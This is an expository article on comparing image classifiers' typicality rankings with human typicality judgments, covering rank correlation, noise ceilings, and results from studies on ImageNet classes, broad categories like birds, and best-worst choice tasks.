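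Average accuracy is a poor measure of whether cleaning has harmed a subgroup. Suppose 1% of pillow photographs show the pillow from below, and cleaning lowers accuracy on them from 70% to 40%. Accuracy for the whole class falls by only 0.3 percentage points, and there is a 61% chance that none of ImageNet's 50 validation photographs of pillows would show one from below. On 100 new photographs taken from below, the same drop would be more than four standard errors. If the drop appears after cleaning but not after removing an equal number of random pillow images, the deleted photographs from that angle should go back into the training set.

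## Comparing the classifier's ranking with human judgments

If several people judge how typical each image in a sample is, we can use their answers to rank the images and compare that ranking with the classifier's. The two agree fairly well when they rank photographs of a single class, such as bananas, but only weakly when they rank the kinds within a broad category, such as different kinds of bird.

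### What to ask people

Lake and colleagues had 30 people in the United States rate photographs on a seven-point scale, where 1 means most typical. Before rating each class, people saw all its pictures together, so they knew how much the pictures varied. Averaging the ratings and reversing the scale gives typical pictures high scores.

People use rating scales differently, so one person's 3 may be another's 5. A best-and-worst task avoids this by having each person pick the most and least typical of a few pictures. With five pictures, the two picks give the order of seven of the ten possible pairs, since the most typical picture ranks above the other four and the three in the middle rank above the least typical. The pick for most typical may be less reliable than the pick for least typical, as it was in Carlini and colleagues' study.

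The question people are asked also affects their answers. In *What Makes a Good Example?* (Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette, 2026), 24 adults saw invented creatures that changed gradually from one form into another. When they could choose only one creature to teach someone about the species, 19 of the 72 answers were the midpoint and 18 were one of the two extremes. When they could choose two or three, their choices moved further towards the extremes. Asking "Which picture would you use to teach a child?" could therefore give a different ranking from asking how well a picture fits one's idea of the category.

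Existing collections can save some of this work. *Estimating scene typicality from human ratings and image features* (2012) describes human rankings of more than 120,000 photographs in 706 scene categories. *Typicality Effects In Visual Memory* (Delmarco, González García and Linde Domingo, 2026) describes a newer set of norms for 2,946 object images.

### Rank correlation

The usual measure of agreement between two orders is Spearman's rank correlation:

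ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of images and d is the difference between an image's ranks in the two orders. Identical orders give ρ = 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. If people rank five images 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the classifier ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

A single image can have a large effect on ρ. If two orders of sixteen images match except that one image moves from first place to last, ρ falls to 0.65. Small disagreements throughout the order could produce the same value, so the images whose ranks differ most are worth examining.

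If both sets of scores follow bell-shaped distributions, a rank correlation of 0.67 means that people and the network agree about 74% of the time on which of two pictures is more typical. A correlation of 0.15 means they agree about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### How high the agreement could go

People disagree about typicality, so even a perfect model of it could not match everyone's answers. Researchers use those answers to estimate the highest score a model could reach, called the noise ceiling.

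For ratings, one can randomly split the raters in half, average each half's ratings and correlate the two orders. Lake and colleagues did this 25 times and found an average correlation of 0.92, which they treat as an approximate upper bound.

The true ceiling is probably a little higher, because each half had only 15 raters. The formula for averaging several training runs also applies to raters, and for all 30 it gives a reliability of 2 × 0.92/(1 + 0.92) = 0.96. A model that ranked the images in their true order would correlate with the 30 raters' average at about √0.96 = 0.98. These formulas are for ordinary correlations, so they are only approximate for ranks.

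A common way to estimate the ceiling for choices is to leave out one person at a time. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) used data from 30 people who each picked the odd one out in the same 1,000 sets of three pictures. It compared each person's answer with the most common answer among the other 29. The two matched 67.8% of the time (guessing would give 33.3%), so a model that scored 65% would be close to the ceiling.

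A ceiling describes agreement only among the people who took part. Raters from one country may agree closely on what an envelope looks like, while people elsewhere picture a different kind.

### Sixteen pictures from each of eight classes

Lake and colleagues chose eight ImageNet classes and found sixteen new photographs of each. They looked for as much variety as possible but used only pictures that each showed one large, unobstructed object. They ranked the pictures by the probability that each of three networks gave to the correct class. For comparison, they tested SIFT, an older method based on simple visual patterns, which they trained on photographs of the same classes.

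| Class | OverFeat | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | SIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Bathtub | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Coffee mug | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Envelope | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Pillow | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Soap dispenser | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Table lamp | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Teapot | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.07 | −0.23 |
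| Average | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.28 |

The networks' averages are well above SIFT's and well below the ceiling. Averaging the three networks' predictions raised the correlation slightly, to 0.71. None of the networks had trained on typicality ratings, so their agreement with people is a by-product of learning to classify.

Lake and colleagues also measured the cosine between each picture's activations and the class centre at every layer. The correlation between these cosines and human judgments rose steadily with depth and reached 0.67 in the top layer. People's rankings therefore do not simply follow colours or edges that an early layer could detect.

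Each class had only sixteen pictures, so the correlations for single classes are very uncertain. A correlation of 0.67 has a 95% interval from about 0.25 to 0.88, so most differences between classes could be due to chance. The poor result for teapots is harder to attribute to chance, because all three networks' rankings matched people's poorly and GoogLeNet's was almost unrelated to them. Lake and colleagues don't explain this result. All three networks ranked the same sixteen pictures, so repeating the test with new pictures of teapots would show whether the problem lies with the class or with those particular pictures.

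Some of the largest disagreements came from classification errors. For example, OverFeat labelled a blue coffee mug as a bucket. A misclassified picture gets a low probability for its own class even if people find it fairly typical.

### Ideals and averages

Other disagreements involved pictures the networks could recognise. People rated yellow bananas without spots highest, while OverFeat scored a spotted banana and a greenish plantain about as highly as these. People's ratings also favoured standard white envelopes more strongly than the network's scores did.

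Lake and colleagues suggest that people may have compared these pictures with an ideal. They cite the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, whose 1985 paper on what makes category members typical distinguishes closeness to an ideal from closeness to the average (central tendency). An ideal diet food, for example, has no calories, though the average one has some.

Faces may be another case. In *Computational modeling of the perceived facial typicality and attractiveness*, Trujillo describes earlier evidence that people compare young white women's faces with an ideal face. This would help explain why people tend to find the typical ones attractive.

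To test whether people judge by an ideal or by the average, one could edit a banana photograph to show different numbers of spots and ask people to rate each version. Suppose the average banana in the collection has six spots. Ratings should peak at around six if people judge by the average, and at zero if they judge by an ideal. For the network, distance to the class centre is a better score for this test than the logit. Because logits favour extremes, the logit might fall with every added spot and rank the spotless banana first for that reason alone.

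The plantain's high score could have a simpler explanation. Many people don't count plantains as bananas, but ImageNet's 1,000 classes include no separate class for them, so training gave the network no reason to tell the two apart. The score would then reflect the list of labels more than a missing ideal.

The network rated couch pillows as more typical than bed pillows, while people did the opposite. Lake and colleagues suggest that this is because ImageNet has too few images of bed pillows. Adding more of them to the training set and retraining the network would test this. If the explanation is right, bed pillows should rise in the network's ranking more than they would if the same number of couch pillow images were added instead.

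### Kinds of bird instead of pictures of one class

Vemuri and colleagues found much weaker agreement in a test of 27 broad categories, such as birds and kitchen utensils. They measured human typicality by the share of 250 people who had listed each category member from memory.

To get a network's ranking, Vemuri and colleagues collected web images of each category member and replaced most of the backgrounds with white. They averaged the network's activations over each member's images, then averaged the results across members to get a centre for the category. A robin's score, for example, was the cosine similarity between the average activations for robins and for birds.

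Of 14 vision networks, a large transformer called ViT-Huge had the highest average rank correlation with human judgments, at 0.146. AlexNet, the oldest, was close behind at 0.140, and InceptionV3 was lowest at 0.015. Because the correlations varied widely between categories, ViT-Huge's average has a standard error of about 0.03. That average is clearly above zero, but not clearly above AlexNet's.

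The paper's text gives the vision networks' average as 0.0365, but the figures in its table average 0.074. The ten networks named in the methods average 0.066, so the choice of networks doesn't explain the difference. The published version by Vemuri and colleagues has the same mismatch. Agreement is weak by either figure, but 0.074 is better to cite because readers can check it against the table.

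The picture-and-text model CLIP reached 0.413, but this depended on how Vemuri and colleagues used it:

| What represents a member | What it was compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Its name | The category's name | 0.412 |
| The average of its images | The average of all members | 0.265 |
| Its name and images together | The same two references together | 0.413 |
| Its images | The category's name | 0.095 |

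The images added almost nothing to the names, so CLIP's 0.413 comes mainly from the names, and 0.265 is the fairer figure to compare with ViT-Huge's 0.146. MiniLM, a pure language model, scored slightly higher than CLIP's 0.413, at 0.429.

Combining MiniLM with AlexNet gave the highest correlation in the study, 0.4995. However, Vemuri and colleagues weighted the two models to fit the same human data they tested on. In a category with 20 members, fitting two unrelated scores this way would produce a correlation of about 0.3 by chance. Fitting the weights on some members and testing on the others would show how much AlexNet adds.

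### Why 0.67 and 0.146 are compatible

A network can rank pictures of pillows much as people do and still predict poorly which birds people consider typical, because the two tasks are so different.

ImageNet has a class for pillows, and training rewards a network for giving every pillow a high pillow score. ImageNet has dozens of classes for particular kinds of bird but none for birds in general, so training rewards the network for distinguishing robins from other birds, not for treating robins as typical birds.

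The human data also differ. Lake and colleagues' raters judged the same pictures that the networks ranked, whereas the people in the data used by Vemuri and colleagues wrote down words without seeing any pictures. How quickly a word comes to mind may depend on how often people read or say it, which a photograph does not show. This could be one reason language models did better than vision networks. Vemuri and colleagues also suggest that the vision networks may rely too much on texture, while people rely more on shape.

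Averaging images reduces the noise from individual photographs. In a trial with birds and the network VGG-19, the correlation was 0.242 with averaged images. When Vemuri and colleagues instead chose one random image of each bird, it ranged from −0.247 to 0.469, with an average of 0.094. However, nobody rated the averaged images, and white backgrounds are unlike most of the photographs that the networks trained on.

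Lake and colleagues tried to make their pictures as varied as possible, which probably raised their correlations, because it is easier to agree on the order of very different pictures than of sixteen ordinary mugs. The scoring method is a less likely cause of the gap. Their cosine to the class centre also gave 0.67, and it is similar to the score Vemuri and colleagues used.

One could separate these causes by changing one at a time. For example, typicality judgements from Stoinski and colleagues for members of 53 broad categories could replace the lists of words while everything else stays the same. An earlier result suggests that this alone wouldn't close the gap. In a study by Upadhyay, Mittal and Varma, cited by Vemuri and colleagues, the correlation between VGG-19's order of birds and people's ratings was only 0.32 and not statistically significant.

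### The most and least typical of five

Inbar and Golan compared networks with people on far more classes than Lake and colleagues did. They used data from the ViSpa experiment, in which 30 to 33 people picked the most and least typical of five pictures in each of 1,500 categories. They kept the 785 categories in which all five pictures clearly belonged, although using all 1,500 gave similar results.

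Their 15 models combined activations from five vision transformers with prototype, exemplar and decision-bound scores. To turn the scores s into predicted answers, they made the probability of choosing picture a as most typical and picture b as least typical proportional to

exp(s_a − s_b)

If five pictures have scores of 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0, the most likely answer, with a probability of 23%, is that the first is the most typical and the last is the least typical. There are 20 possible answers, so a random guess would be right 5% of the time.

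The best model, which used the prototype score with activations from an ImageNet classifier, predicted 15.3% of people's answers. Its lead over the other models was not consistently significant. The ceiling, estimated by leaving out one person at a time, was 32.75%, so the best model covered a little over a third of the distance from chance to the ceiling.

These percentages are low partly because both picks have to be right. If the two picks are independent and about equally difficult, 15.3% means getting each one right about 39% of the time, compared with 22% for guessing and 57% at the ceiling.

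The models scored similarly, but Inbar and Golan's simulations could tell all 15 apart, so different models must be matching people on partly different pictures. A more efficient experiment would select or generate sets of five on which the models disagree, so that each answer favors some models over others.

### Other networks and other kinds of judgement

*What is the doggest dog?* (Filus and Domańska, 2025) compared typicality across just over 40 ImageNet networks of different designs. According to a summary of the paper, the networks shared much of their typicality order and largely agreed with people. The summary gives no correlation, so the agreement with people could be close to Lake and colleagues' 0.67 or much weaker.

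Typicality also affects how quickly people respond. In *Modeling typicality in human action perception with CLIP representations* (Durovic, Mur and colleagues, 2026), people saw photographs of five actions, including cooking and golf, for 300 milliseconds each and judged whether a word matched the picture. They confirmed a match faster when the picture's CLIP activations were closer to the average for that action. A version of CLIP trained on 15 million images instead of 400 million predicted response times less well, as did a network trained on the same 15 million images without text. The amount of training data may therefore matter as much as training with text.

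The classifier's ranking can also be compared with people's error rates. *L-WISE* (2024) reports that, in a test with 16 kinds of animal, people made fewer mistakes on pictures with a higher logit for the correct class. The logits came from a network trained to resist small pixel changes, and they predicted people's error rates better than earlier methods did.

Battleday and colleagues instead measured how much people agree on a label, collecting about 50 answers for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. People largely agreed on most of the photographs, so this measure separates clear pictures from ambiguous ones but is little help in judging which of two clear pictures is more typical. A strange aircraft that everyone calls an airplane would score as highly as an ordinary one.

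*Category information in real-world scenes* (Yang, 2025) compared several models with people's judgements of how similar scenes are. In a convolutional network trained on scenes, the last layer before the classification layer matched people well, with a correlation of 0.74 between the two sets of distances. GPT-4o, given the same instructions as the human participants, matched them best. Some of the mismatch between people and ordinary classifiers may therefore arise because the classifiers aren't given the instructions that people get.

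### What agreement and disagreement can show

Agreement means the classifier's score captures some of what people mean by typical, but the classifier and people may rely on different features. If most good pictures of mugs are also well lit, a network could match people's order by responding to the lighting.

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, found differences of this kind. They took 4.7 million human answers to an odd-one-out task, generated 20 million answers from the network VGG-16, and extracted about 70 dimensions from each set. The similarities between objects in the two sets had an overall correlation of 0.55, and the best-matching pairs of dimensions reached about 0.80.

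Some images scored high on a human dimension and low on the matching network dimension, or the reverse. For example, some animals scored high on the human dimension for animals but very low on the network's. Cages and mesh, which often appear with animals, also scored high on the network's dimension. People and the network often picked the same odd one out even when their choices depended on different dimensions.

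The same search works for a typicality ranking. Subtracting each image's rank among people from its rank in the network shows where the two disagree most, in both directions. If the images that the network ranks much higher than people do often show a cage, the network may be using the cage as a shortcut, which edited images can test. A disagreement isn't automatically the network's mistake, because people may be judging by an ideal or may be unfamiliar with that kind of object.

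Adjusting a network to fit people's answers makes agreement harder to interpret. Avitan and Golan generated artificial answers from one of 20 networks, then let all 20 reweight their activations to fit those answers. Even with millions of answers, the network that had produced them matched them best less than 80% of the time. Without this adjustment, a network has less flexibility to match people's answers for the wrong reasons.

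Accuracy doesn't measure how closely a network's categories resemble people's. Two networks could label all sixteen teapots correctly and rank them in opposite orders. Both would have 100% accuracy, but if one network's ranking had a correlation of 0.7 with people's, the other's would have a correlation of −0.7. Training rewards correct labels and has no target for the order of images within a class.

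In the ImageNet contest, groups of GoogLeNet networks had an error rate of 6.7% when allowed five guesses per picture, compared with 16.4% for groups of AlexNet networks. But when Lake and colleagues ranked pictures by probability, GoogLeNet's ranking agreed slightly less with people's (0.63) than AlexNet's did (0.67). When they ranked the same pictures by logit, GoogLeNet rose to 0.69 and AlexNet stayed at 0.67, so which network agrees better with people depends on the score used.
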